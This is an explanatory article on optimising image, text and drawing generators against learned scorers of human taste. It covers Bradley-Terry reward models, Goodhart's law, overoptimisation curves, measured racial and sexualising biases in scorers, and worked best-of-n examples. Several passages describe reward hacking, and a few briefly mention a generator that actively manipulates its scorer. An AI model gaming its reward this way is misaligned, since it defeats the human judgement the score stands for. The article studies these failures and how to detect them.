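# Optimising generative models against learned scorers of human taste: how the scores are gamed and how human comparisons reveal it

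## Optimising for taste through an automatic scorer

A program that generates images, text or sound can produce far more candidates than a person could review. Its makers therefore often use a second model, a scorer, to predict what people would like, and keep the candidates it rates highest. *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model* (Krol and McCormack, 2026) describes an artist who used such a model to guide the evolution of an abstract line-drawing program. After several generations the drawings often came out "too dark and dense", and telling the model to avoid density did not fully fix the problem.

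A search can keep raising the predicted preference after the real preference has stopped rising. How this happens, and how anyone would notice, depends on how the search and the scorer interact.

### The loop

A generator (the drawing program, an image model, a language model) proposes a batch of candidates. The scorer returns a number for each one, or picks the winner of each pair. That number, the proxy score, stands in for human preference, meaning what a stated person or group would choose if they saw the outputs. A search rule then determines what happens next.

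The rule may simply keep the top candidate and stop. In a local search, the program makes a small change to the best text so far and keeps the change if the score goes up. An evolutionary search takes several high-scoring candidates as parents, mixes their parameters (crossover), alters some at random (mutation) and sends the offspring back to the scorer. Training changes the generator itself, so that outputs resembling the high-scoring ones become more likely. The cycle then repeats with the next batch, and nobody needs to look at the outputs until the end.

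Researchers who train language models call the scorer a reward model, and those who work on evolutionary computing call it a fitness function. "Verifier" and "proxy" are also common terms.

People used to do the scoring themselves. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers on evolutionary searches in which a human user rates every candidate. Fatigue usually ended such a search after 10 or 20 generations. The population could be no larger than what fit on one screen or, for sounds and films, which play one after another, what the user could remember. One drawing system in the survey shows 20 images at a time, so a user who lasts 20 generations sees 400 images, which is very few for a program with a dozen adjustable parameters.

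The website Picbreeder avoided fatigue by spreading the work among its visitors, who bred images from one another's creations and published 9,758 of them between 2008 and about 2016. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of the site in which vision-language models replace the visitors. These models take both images and text, and can be prompted to act as judges. In each session a model picks parents from 15 images, receives their offspring, and repeats this until the 20th generation, when it publishes one image. Ten agents work in parallel, and a run produces a few thousand published images. Earle and colleagues find the human archive "more evocative and diverse", though this is their own impression and they did not test it with blind judges.

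Money limits human comparison as much as raters' stamina does. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired trained annotators to compare images that generators had made from users' prompts. In two months they collected 136,892 compared pairs across 8,878 prompts. They call human evaluation the touchstone but say that labour costs make it hard to scale up. Once a scorer exists, another hundred thousand judgements require only computing time.

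Decades of attempts have not produced a general formula for taste. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) notes that it has always been hard in evolutionary computing to define a goal that a machine can measure, especially an aesthetic one. The appeal of a drawing is harder to compute than the length of a travelling salesperson's route, so researchers either train a model on people's recorded choices or prompt a large general model to judge.

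### Learning a score from pairs

The usual raw material is a comparison. Most people find it easier to say which of two images they like better than to give each a mark out of ten. To turn such choices into a score, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a single number r and sets the chance that a judge picks A over B at

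P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose drawing A scores 1.2 and drawing B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/(1 + 0.45) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 people in 100 will choose A. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives 88.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, nor does a claim that a search "doubled the score". But a rise of 0.8 corresponds to the 69% probability given above, if the scorer is right.

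A network reads the prompt and a candidate and outputs r, and training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. It does this by minimising the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over all recorded pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the judge picked A and 1.17 if the judge picked B. The correction to the two scores is more than twice as large in the second case, and in the opposite direction. Rankings can also be used, by splitting them into pairs. Xu and colleagues' annotators ranked between four and nine images for each prompt, and a ranking of nine without ties contains 36 pairs.

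The model is simple because it makes assumptions that real data often break. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), one number captures them, only differences in that number matter, and it makes no difference which annotator is judging.

Suppose half the annotators prefer dense drawings and half prefer sparse ones. A scorer that fits their pooled choices gives a dense and a sparse drawing the same score, even though every annotator prefers one to the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling many people's comparisons yields a score that depends on how the researchers sampled and combined the choices, rather than a neutral "human preference". One way to avoid pooling is to train the scorer on one person's ratings. In *Understanding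 Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning*, McCormack and Lomas (2020) trained a scorer on 1,421 images that a single artist, Lomas, had rated, and held out another 353 of his rated images to check its predictions.

### Selection pressure and Goodhart's law

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-n, which generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Selection pressure, meaning how strongly a process favours high-scoring outputs, increases with n, from very little with two images to a lot with a thousand. An evolutionary search keeps adding pressure because it selects again in every generation.

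KL divergence is a common measure of how far selection has shifted the outputs from what the generator would have produced on its own. It is the average, over outputs produced with selection, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. If nothing has changed, it is zero. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses an exact-looking formula throughout, log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.6 for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. At these larger sizes, each tenfold increase in candidates adds about 2.3.

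KL divergence measures how much the outputs have changed, but not whether they have improved. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods, because training a generator on the scorer's scores increases it far more than best-of-n does.

The failure that appears under optimisation pressure is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Gao and colleagues trace the wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. For a scorer of taste, the regularity is the link between the proxy score and what people like. That link held in the scorer's training data, where nobody was yet choosing outputs by their score.

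Overoptimisation is the stage at which more selection still raises the proxy score but lowers human preference. Before that stage, more selection typically raises both. Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in preference with a gold scorer, a larger model that stood in for human judges.

Lambert distinguishes between overoptimisation and overfitting, two problems that are easy to confuse. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. A generator that overoptimises gets better at earning a high score, even on new prompts, but the score doesn't quite measure what people want.

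### A noisy, a biased and an exploited scorer

When a high-scoring image disappoints, people tend to say that the search "hacked" the scorer. Often something duller has happened.

A noisy scorer makes errors with no pattern, rating one drawing a little too high and the next a little too low. The top candidate out of a hundred is probably both good and lucky, so its score is likely to overstate its quality. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. More selection is then inefficient but doesn't make the outputs worse on average. If the noise varies as much as quality does, a candidate that scores two points above average is on average one point better than average.

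A biased scorer's errors lean in one direction. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the scorer may reward length itself, even where extra length no longer helps. This bias exists whether or not anyone optimises against the scorer, and it may do no harm for a long time. If all the candidates are about equally long, it does not affect the choice.

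A scorer can also match human judges poorly before any search begins. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which a vision-language model and human participants chose from the same pairs of simulated creatures in the first generation, before selection could have caused any disagreement. They agreed on 62.2% of choices for "weirdly", 55.6% for "solemnly" and 43.3% for "adorably", where chance would give 50%. The samples were small, with 30 selections at a time, so the figure for "adorably" is compatible with chance.

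Exploiting a scorer means raising its proxy score through features that people do not value, which requires both a flaw in the scorer and a search that finds it. For example, a hypothetical scorer adds a bonus for dark ink to each drawing's real appeal. An early drawing has an appeal of 1.0 and no bonus, so its proxy score is 1.0. Many generations later, the search has settled on a drawing with an appeal of 0.2 and a bonus of 2.0, which gives a proxy score of 2.2. Yet by the Bradley-Terry formula, people who saw both drawings would pick the early one 69% of the time.

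None of this requires intent. The search kept dark ink because it scored well. Gao and colleagues treat a generator that actively manipulates its scorer as a separate case, and they thought their own 2022 models were too weak to do this.

The evidence of gaming is a proxy score that rises while human preference stays flat or falls in blind comparisons, where the judges don't know where each output came from. In the simplest test, an experimenter pairs outputs from early in the search with outputs from late in it, shuffles the order, and measures the win rate, which is the share of pairs in which judges prefer the late output. If the win rate falls clearly below 50% while the score rises, well-behaved noise cannot be the explanation.

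A flat win rate is weaker evidence of exploitation. The score may have risen mostly because of noise, or there may have been too few judgements to detect a real difference. A hundred comparisons leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Exploitation is more likely when some visible feature, such as density, increases along with the score. The artist's complaint about dark drawings is a good reason to run the test but cannot replace it, because the artist knew how the drawings were made.

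Many experimenters save money by checking with a second model instead of people. This can be a gold scorer or a held-out scorer, which the search never optimises. A drop in its score is a useful warning, but a rise is weaker evidence of improvement because the two scorers may share the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues concede that results from their own setup might not carry over to real judges if reward models' errors are correlated.

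### Taste has no answer key

Some generated outputs are easy to check, such as the answer to a sum or a program that comes with tests. Lambert describes a separate branch of training for such tasks, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker replaces the learned scorer. People and models can game checkers too, for instance by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else, but a better test can usually show whether a suspected case is real.

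Judgements of taste can be checked only against more people's opinions, which are unsteady. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, since a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Takagi found that the same user's ratings of the same image or sound fluctuate over time. McCormack and Lomas, drawing on psychological models of aesthetic judgement, note that it also depends on the viewer's mood, past experience and the setting in which the work appears, none of which is available to a scorer given only the image.

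Different people also disagree. Xu and colleagues gave their annotators written criteria and training, and had inspectors double-check the work. Two annotators still agreed on only about 65% of image pairs, and the researchers agreed among themselves on about 71%. If every pair split the crowd 77 to 23, two people picked at random would agree about 65% of the time. Even a perfect scorer, one that always picked the majority's favourite, would then disagree with a randomly chosen annotator 23% of the time.

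## How scorers of human taste are built and what they misjudge

Many of the known errors of scorers trace back to their builders' choices of inputs and training data. Some scorers take only an image, some also take the prompt, and some take two images at once. They are also trained on different material, such as web captions, ratings out of ten or millions of votes between pairs of images.

### Aesthetic predictors and CLIP

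One of the simplest scorers is the LAION aesthetic predictor, named after the non-profit that released it. It is built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. CLIP turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives matching images and captions similar vectors. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, describe the predictor as a linear estimator on top of CLIP, meaning it multiplies each number in the image's vector by a weight and adds the results. The weights are learned from people's ratings of images. The predictor doesn't use the prompt, so an attractive picture of a beach gets the same high score whether the user asked for a beach or a tractor.

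CLIP can also act as a scorer by itself. The score is usually the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's vector, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It measures how well the image matches the prompt and is not based on data about human preferences.

Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, found a way to get a judgement of quality out of CLIP without any further training. Their method, CLIP-IQA, compares the image with two opposite prompts, "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", and passes the two similarities through a softmax, a function that turns numbers into shares that add up to 1:

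score = exp(s_good) / (exp(s_good) + exp(s_bad))

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.25 to "Good photo." and 0.23 to "Bad photo." Putting these values straight into the formula gives a score of 0.505, barely above the neutral 0.5. CLIP's similarities fall in a narrow band, so its standard output multiplies them by about 100 first. The gap is then 2 and the score is 0.88. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that it compares two sentences as descriptions of one image.

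The second prompt is meant to remove ambiguity. Wang and colleagues point out that "a rich image" could be one full of detail or one that shows wealth, and an opposite helps to fix the meaning. On KonIQ-10k, a collection of photographs that people had rated for quality, the rank correlation between CLIP-IQA and the human ratings was 0.695, where 1 would mean an identical order. The best models trained on those ratings reached about 0.92. CLIP-IQA is also sensitive to the wording of its prompts. When Wang and colleagues changed them to "A photo of good." and its opposite, the correlation fell to 0.116.

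### Models trained on comparisons

Xu and colleagues describe ImageReward, their 2023 scorer, as the first general-purpose model of human preference for generated images. It uses BLIP, an existing image-and-text model, to extract and combine features from a prompt and one image, and a small network turns the result into a single number. They trained ImageReward with the Bradley-Terry loss on their 137,000 expert comparisons. The model overfitted quickly, and they got the best results by freezing 70% of BLIP's layers and training the rest.

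On 6,399 comparisons from prompts kept out of training, ImageReward chose the image that the annotators preferred 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor and 54.8% for CLIP similarity. Two annotators agree on about 65% of pairs, so ImageReward did about as well on this test as another annotator would have.

Later scorers apply the same method to more data and, eventually, larger base models. PickScore (2023) fine-tunes CLIP on about 500,000 choices by visitors to a website, who typed their own prompts and picked the image they liked better. HPSv2 (2023) also fine-tunes CLIP, using about 800,000 comparisons of images from several generators. Its annotators prioritised image quality over fidelity to the prompt. HPSv3 (2025) replaces CLIP with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model and uses about a million comparisons.

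A much larger scorer comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where visitors vote blind between two images. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on about 5 million of these votes, covering images from more than 100 generators. They also trained versions on fewer votes and used each version, alongside other checks, to train an image generator. Gemini 3.5 Flash, standing in for human judges, then compared the generator's images from before and after this training. The trained generator's win rate was 53.7% when the scorer had been trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set, so most of the gain came from the first 100,000 votes.

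### Prompted judges

A general vision-language model can judge images without any preference data. It takes one or more images, the prompt and instructions, and returns a score, a winner or a written critique. In VQAScore, the model answers whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and the score is the probability it assigns to "Yes".

Small models are bad at reasoning about which image people will prefer until they are trained to do it. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted a 7-billion-parameter model without this training to reason about ImageReward's test pairs, and it matched the human choice 55.4% of the time. After training on human comparisons, it matched about 67% of the time. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter judge trained to give reasons beat all the open single-number scorers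 it was tested against on three benchmarks, and came close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Another design breaks the judgement into small questions. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer 61 yes/no questions about an image, such as whether its details are refined. The score is a weighted sum of the "yes" answers, and a logistic regression on 44,000 human comparisons sets the weights. Annotators agreed on 89% of the yes/no answers, far more often than ImageReward's annotators agreed on overall preference, but how much each answer should count is still a matter of taste.

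Judges that see two images at once may choose differently depending on which image comes first. *Think Before You Score* (2026) found that this happened often, especially with smaller models, and that average accuracy hides it. A judge that changes its choice when the order changes is right once and wrong once, which counts as 50% on that pair. An average accuracy of 80% could therefore come from a judge that is consistently right on 80% of pairs and consistently wrong on the rest, or from one that is consistently right on 60% and changes its choice with the order on the other 40%.

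Comparing every pair of 24 candidates also takes 276 calls to the model, while scoring them one at a time takes 24. Gambashidze and colleagues instead pick one image at random as an anchor and compare each of the others with it.

### Which scorers are in use in 2026

*MJ-Bench* (2024) listed the six most popular single-number scorers: CLIP, BLIP, the LAION aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2.1. Larger models have since overtaken them on benchmarks, but researchers still use some of them. *Arena-T2I Hard* (June 2026) describes PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward 2.0 as its reward models. In October, Ban and colleagues trained generators on PickScore as well as on Arena's own scorer. One of the existing training recipes they compared against combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity.

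| Scorer | Input | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Image | People's marks for images | One number |
| CLIP similarity | Image and prompt | Captioned web images | Cosine similarity |
| ImageReward (2023) | Image and prompt | 137,000 expert comparisons | One number |
| PickScore (2023) | Image and prompt | About 500,000 choices by website visitors | One number |
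| HPSv2 (2023) | Image and prompt | About 800,000 comparisons | One number |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Image and prompt | About 1 million comparisons | One number |
| UnifiedReward 2.0 | Image and prompt | Human comparisons and marks for images, edits and video | One number |
| VisionReward (2026) | Image and prompt | 3 million yes/no answers and 44,000 comparisons | Weighted sum of 61 answers |
| Arena's scorer (2026) | Image and prompt | About 5 million public votes | One number |
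| Prompted vision-language model | One or more images, prompt and instructions | General text and images; preference data optional | Mark, winner or critique |

The newest scorer may not be the best one to optimise. Ban and colleagues used their full recipe to train one generator with PickScore and another with Arena's scorer. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the PickScore version beat the untrained original in 62.6% of comparisons and the Arena version beat it in 66.0%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the order reversed, with the PickScore version winning 62.3% and the Arena version 57.2%.

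### Where the errors come from

Scorers learn from the images that were available when people voted. ImageReward's comparisons use images from early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Gambashidze and colleagues trained a newer model to predict absolute marks from the same data, and it gave most high-quality modern images the maximum, so its marks can't be used to choose between them. The model had learned to tell bad 2022 images from decent ones, and almost everything made since then is excellent by that standard.

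Xu, Huang and colleagues tested how well scorers judge new images. HPSv2 matched human choices on 83.3% of pairs from its own dataset, but on only 55.6% of pairs from a new test set made with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. PickScore fell from 79.8% to 57.6%, and their own scorer, VisionReward, fell from 81.7% to 59.5%. The newer generator may not be the only reason for these drops. HPSv2's dataset mixes generators of different quality, so many of its pairs are probably easy to judge, whereas both images in each new pair came from the same generator. The new set also has only 500 pairs, too few to rank scorers that are two or three points apart.

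Some of the scorers' measured error comes from errors in the benchmarks. *RubricRM* (2026) found mismatched images and wrong preference labels in GenAI-Bench, a widely used test set, and filtered them out to make a cleaner version.

A scorer may also have learned little about the kind of image it is scoring. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared four scorers with human ratings on 500 pairs of images from a Southeast Asian dataset. The best scorer, VisionReward, agreed with the human ratings on which image was better in 46.6% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the test counted ties as misses and VisionReward can produce ties when it sums its yes/no answers.

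Scorers can also err by rewarding features that merely correlate with preference, as length can in text. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists brightness, contrast, saturation and aesthetic style as features that a generator can exploit while ignoring the prompt. Ban and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly altering brightness, contrast and saturation during training to make them less predictive of the votes.

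Sometimes people write the shortcut into a scorer by hand. *Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (2023) extended CLIP-IQA with prompts that give reasons, such as "This is a good photo because it is light", which is paired with a prompt that calls a photo bad because it is dark. A search guided by that pair would favour brightness in every picture, including night scenes.

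Scorers also make errors because they lack information. The aesthetic predictor does not receive the prompt, so it cannot take into account that the user asked for a cartoon. Many CLIP models shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which can erase fine detail that a person would notice. Even a scorer that receives the prompt may learn to make little use of it if voters seldom judge images by how well they match it. Ban and colleagues report that preference scorers largely fail to detect whether every requested object is present, because pairwise votes only weakly reflect this. As a result, their generators added garbled text that nobody had requested and produced photorealistic images when the prompt had specified another style.

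### Measured biases

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested how optimising images for a scorer changes the people in them. They kept three image generators fixed and raised each image's score by repeatedly adjusting the random noise it starts from. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", did not mention race or gender, but the researchers chose starting noise that produced people from particular groups. A classifier labelled each person's apparent race before and after the adjustments.

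Of the images that first showed a Black person, 86% showed a White person after optimisation with HPS, and 81% did after optimisation with ImageReward. As a control, the researchers ran the same search to optimise the amount of fine-grained detail in the image, which has nothing to do with taste, and 10% changed in this way. With PickScore only 8% did, but it had a different bias. In a separate test with prompts that did specify race and gender, optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

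The scorers show these preferences even without the search. When Abdel Magid and colleagues scored existing sets of images that differed mainly in race and gender, HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". For prompts that named an occupation, the gap between the scores for women and men tended to follow women's share of that job in the United States.

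All the measurements in the optimisation test came from classifiers, and the race classifier relies on CLIP, which HPS is also built on. This overlap is unlikely to explain the result, since ImageReward uses BLIP and shows the same pattern. It is still unclear whether the scorers learned the bias from their annotators' preferences or picked it up elsewhere, because nobody asked people to compare the same images.

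*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP are also biased against richly detailed images, because a short prompt cannot describe everything in them. The paper approximates CLIP's score as the information shared by the image and the prompt, divided by the square root of the product of the information in each. If a prompt holds 4 units of information, a plain image with 5 units, including all 4 from the prompt, scores 4/√20, or 0.89. A richer image with 9 units, including the same 4, scores only 4/√36, or 0.67, even though it also shows everything the user asked for.

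To test this, they had a language model expand short prompts into detailed ones, generated images from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and compared the scores. With the detailed prompts, CLIP's average score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward's from 0.955 to 0.914, while the aesthetic predictor's rose from 6.56 to 6.78. PickScore and HPSv2 fell only very slightly. Even ImageReward's drop is small, since under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 0.04 corresponds to a predicted preference split of about 51 to 49.

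In a second test, Ba and colleagues paired images people had preferred in PickScore's original dataset with new, detailed ones. PickScore rated the detailed image higher in 75% of pairs, ImageReward in 58% and CLIP in 53%. However, the detailed images came from a newer generator, and the researchers assumed they were better instead of asking people. Together, the two tests make a good case that CLIP and ImageReward undervalue detail, but they do not establish that every preference scorer penalises it.

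Prompted judges can agree with people's overall verdicts while weighing an image's attributes differently. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026) had more than 40 AI researchers rate pairs of images overall and on six attributes, including style, anatomy and whether the requested objects were present. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.46 and PickScore's at 0.50. But people's overall ratings correlated with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, which correlated strongly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings.

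The researchers then tested anatomy separately, using rendered human bodies, half of which had impossible joints. A human evaluator classified 78.2% correctly, while GPT-4o got 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models often labelled running or kicking bodies as deformed. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do. But the result shows that a model can have a respectable overall correlation and still do little better than guessing at a task the human evaluator usually got right.

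### Why average accuracy says little about the top

The standard measure of a scorer is its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the same order as people do. ImageReward is wrong on about one pair of individual images in three. Yet when Xu and colleagues used it to rank six image generators by their average score over 1,000 images each, the order was identical to the one from human judging. Averaging can make a mediocre scorer look excellent because it cancels many of the errors on individual images, but those errors still matter when a search uses the scorer to choose a single image.

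Picking the best of several is also harder than ordering a pair. In a test with eight images per prompt, ImageReward's first choice was the best image only 39.6% of the time, partly because the best image has to beat seven others. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for text scorers, therefore reports both pairwise accuracy and how often a scorer ranks the preferred answer first out of four.

The gap can be much wider when there are many candidates. Suppose a search produces 1,000 images, which form 499,500 pairs. Scorer A ranks them all correctly, except that it reverses the order of the best 100. Only 4,950 pairs are wrong, so its accuracy is 99%, but the image it ranks first is the 100th best. Scorer B ranks the best 100 correctly and reverses the order of the other 900. Its accuracy is 19%, but it ranks the best image first.

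Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a general version of this for language models trained on a scorer. They express each output's true quality as a rank from 0 to 1, and assume that the scorer shuffles these ranks according to some function f, so that an output of quality q gets the score f(q). The average quality after training is then

average quality = ∫ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

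Here u is a score, f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the output that received it, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The factor exp(u/β) gives more weight to high scores, and lowering β increases this selection pressure. The top tenth of scores gets about 15% of the total weight at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, as selection pressure increased, a scorer that ranked only the best 10% correctly soon did almost as well as a perfect one.

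The theorem assumes that the score depends only on quality, which rules out an important kind of error, such as favouring the brighter of two equally good outputs. Real scorers can make this error, so ranking quality correctly among typical outputs does not guarantee a good result.

Scorers have difficulty learning to rank the best images because their training data contain few comparisons between them. If annotators compare images picked at random, only one pair in 10,000 will contain two images from the best 1%. A dataset the size of ImageReward's would hold about 14 such pairs, hardly enough to learn what separates an excellent image from a very good one. Builders can add good examples from a stronger generator, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a scorer trained on them may learn superficial features of that generator's images instead of what makes them good.

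Accuracy also depends on which pairs the test contains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmarks use ready-made outputs, while in training the scorer scores whatever the current model produces. If the two kinds of output differ a lot, benchmark accuracy can be misleading. The same applies to a search, because the late candidates have all been through selection by the scorer and may be unlike anything in the benchmark.

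## Why stronger selection separates the score from human preference

A scorer's error matters only if it affects an output that the search selects. Stronger selection changes which outputs are selected, and so which errors matter. Two small calculations show that the effect on human preference depends on the kind of error. In one, people like the results better however strong the selection is. In the other, they like the results better at first, but as selection gets stronger they come to like them less than outputs picked at random.

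### Independent noise

Suppose each drawing has a quality X, meaning how much its intended audience would like it, and the scorer returns X plus an error Z that is unrelated to X. If both follow normal distributions, the average quality of the drawings that score s is

E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E is an average and Var a variance. Gao and colleagues, who prove the formula, show that it also holds approximately when the errors are not normal but are very small. The fraction at the end is quality's share of the variation in scores. If both averages are 0 and both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, so half of any gain in score is real.

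The highest of 100 samples from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top-scoring drawing of 100 has an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77. If these were Bradley-Terry scores, people would choose a drawing with a quality of 1.77 over an average one 85% of the time, while the score of 3.55 predicts 97%.

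With 1,000 candidates, the winner's score rises to 4.58 and its quality to 2.29, so quality still improves as the gap between them widens. Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain why quality eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They conclude that either the noise did not meet these assumptions or something other than noise contributed.

### A rare exploit

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with only three possible outputs.

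| Output | How often the generator produces it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. The exploit is the worst output but gets the highest score because this feature is at its maximum of 1.0, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 in the two common outputs.

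This scorer would pass most tests. Its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality over the generator's ordinary outputs, and it would correctly order 92% of random pairs of those outputs, excluding pairs of identical outputs.

Gans uses the example to study training, but it is easy to extend to best-of-n. The exploit wins whenever it appears among the n candidates, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The mediocre output wins only if all n candidates are mediocre, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. The good output wins in all other cases. The winner's averages are therefore

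quality = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

score = 0.64 − 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.14 × 0.49ⁿ

| n | Chance that the exploit wins | Average quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 | 0.613 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.808 | 0.624 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 | 0.637 |

At first, selection mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones. By n = 4, the chance that all the candidates are mediocre is only 6%, so little improvement remains. But each extra candidate still adds almost two percentage points to the exploit's chance of winning. From n = 19 onwards, the selected output is on average worse than a random pick. Between n = 4 and n = 100, the score rises by only 0.024, while quality falls by 0.378.

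The exploit beats the good output by only 0.02, but best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 20 would have the same effect. Training can respond differently to the same flaw. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified form of policy-gradient training, which adjusts a generator step by step towards higher scores. Each output influences a step in proportion to its current probability. They prove that wrong scores have a negligible effect over a fixed length of training if the wrongly scored outputs are rare enough at the start. Those outputs have to be rarer if training is longer. Best-of-n lacks this protection because an exploit has to appear only once among the n samples to be selected over the good output.

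### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the failures covered by Goodhart's law into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues apply these types to learned scorers.

The noise example is the regressional type. The score is quality plus noise, so the highest-scoring outputs have scores partly inflated by noise and are worse than those scores suggest.

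In an extremal failure, selection moves the outputs into a region where the usual link between score and quality no longer holds. The rare exploit is an example. Of the two common outputs, the one with the higher score is better, and the link fails only for an output that the generator seldom produces. Gao and colleagues also class the bias towards longer answers as an extremal failure, because a search can push answers past the point where extra length helps.

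A causal failure occurs when a scorer rewards a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. Suppose the best drawings in the training data all came from one skilled artist, who signed them. A scorer could learn to reward signatures, and a search would then add signatures to bad drawings. Gao and colleagues expect this type of failure to look much like noise in their experiments, because the search optimises something useless but not necessarily harmful. The types of failure can overlap. In Gans's example, the irrelevant feature doesn't improve quality, but the results get worse only because the feature is strongest in a bad output.

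In an adversarial failure, the generator manipulates its scorer. Neither example requires this. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves they measured may not hold for models capable of such manipulation.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues (2022) were the first to carefully measure overoptimisation in learned scorers. A "gold" scorer with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons.

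They then optimised a language model's answers against each small scorer, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the small scorer's scores. For each method, they plotted the gold score against the KL divergence.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives only an upper bound. In the rare-exploit example, it gives 3.6 at n = 100, while the true divergence is 3.1. The true divergence cannot exceed log 50, or 3.9, because best-of-n can at most return the exploit every time.

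With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at 0. α sets how fast it first rises, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Both constants depend on the method and the scorer. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β exp(α/β − 1).

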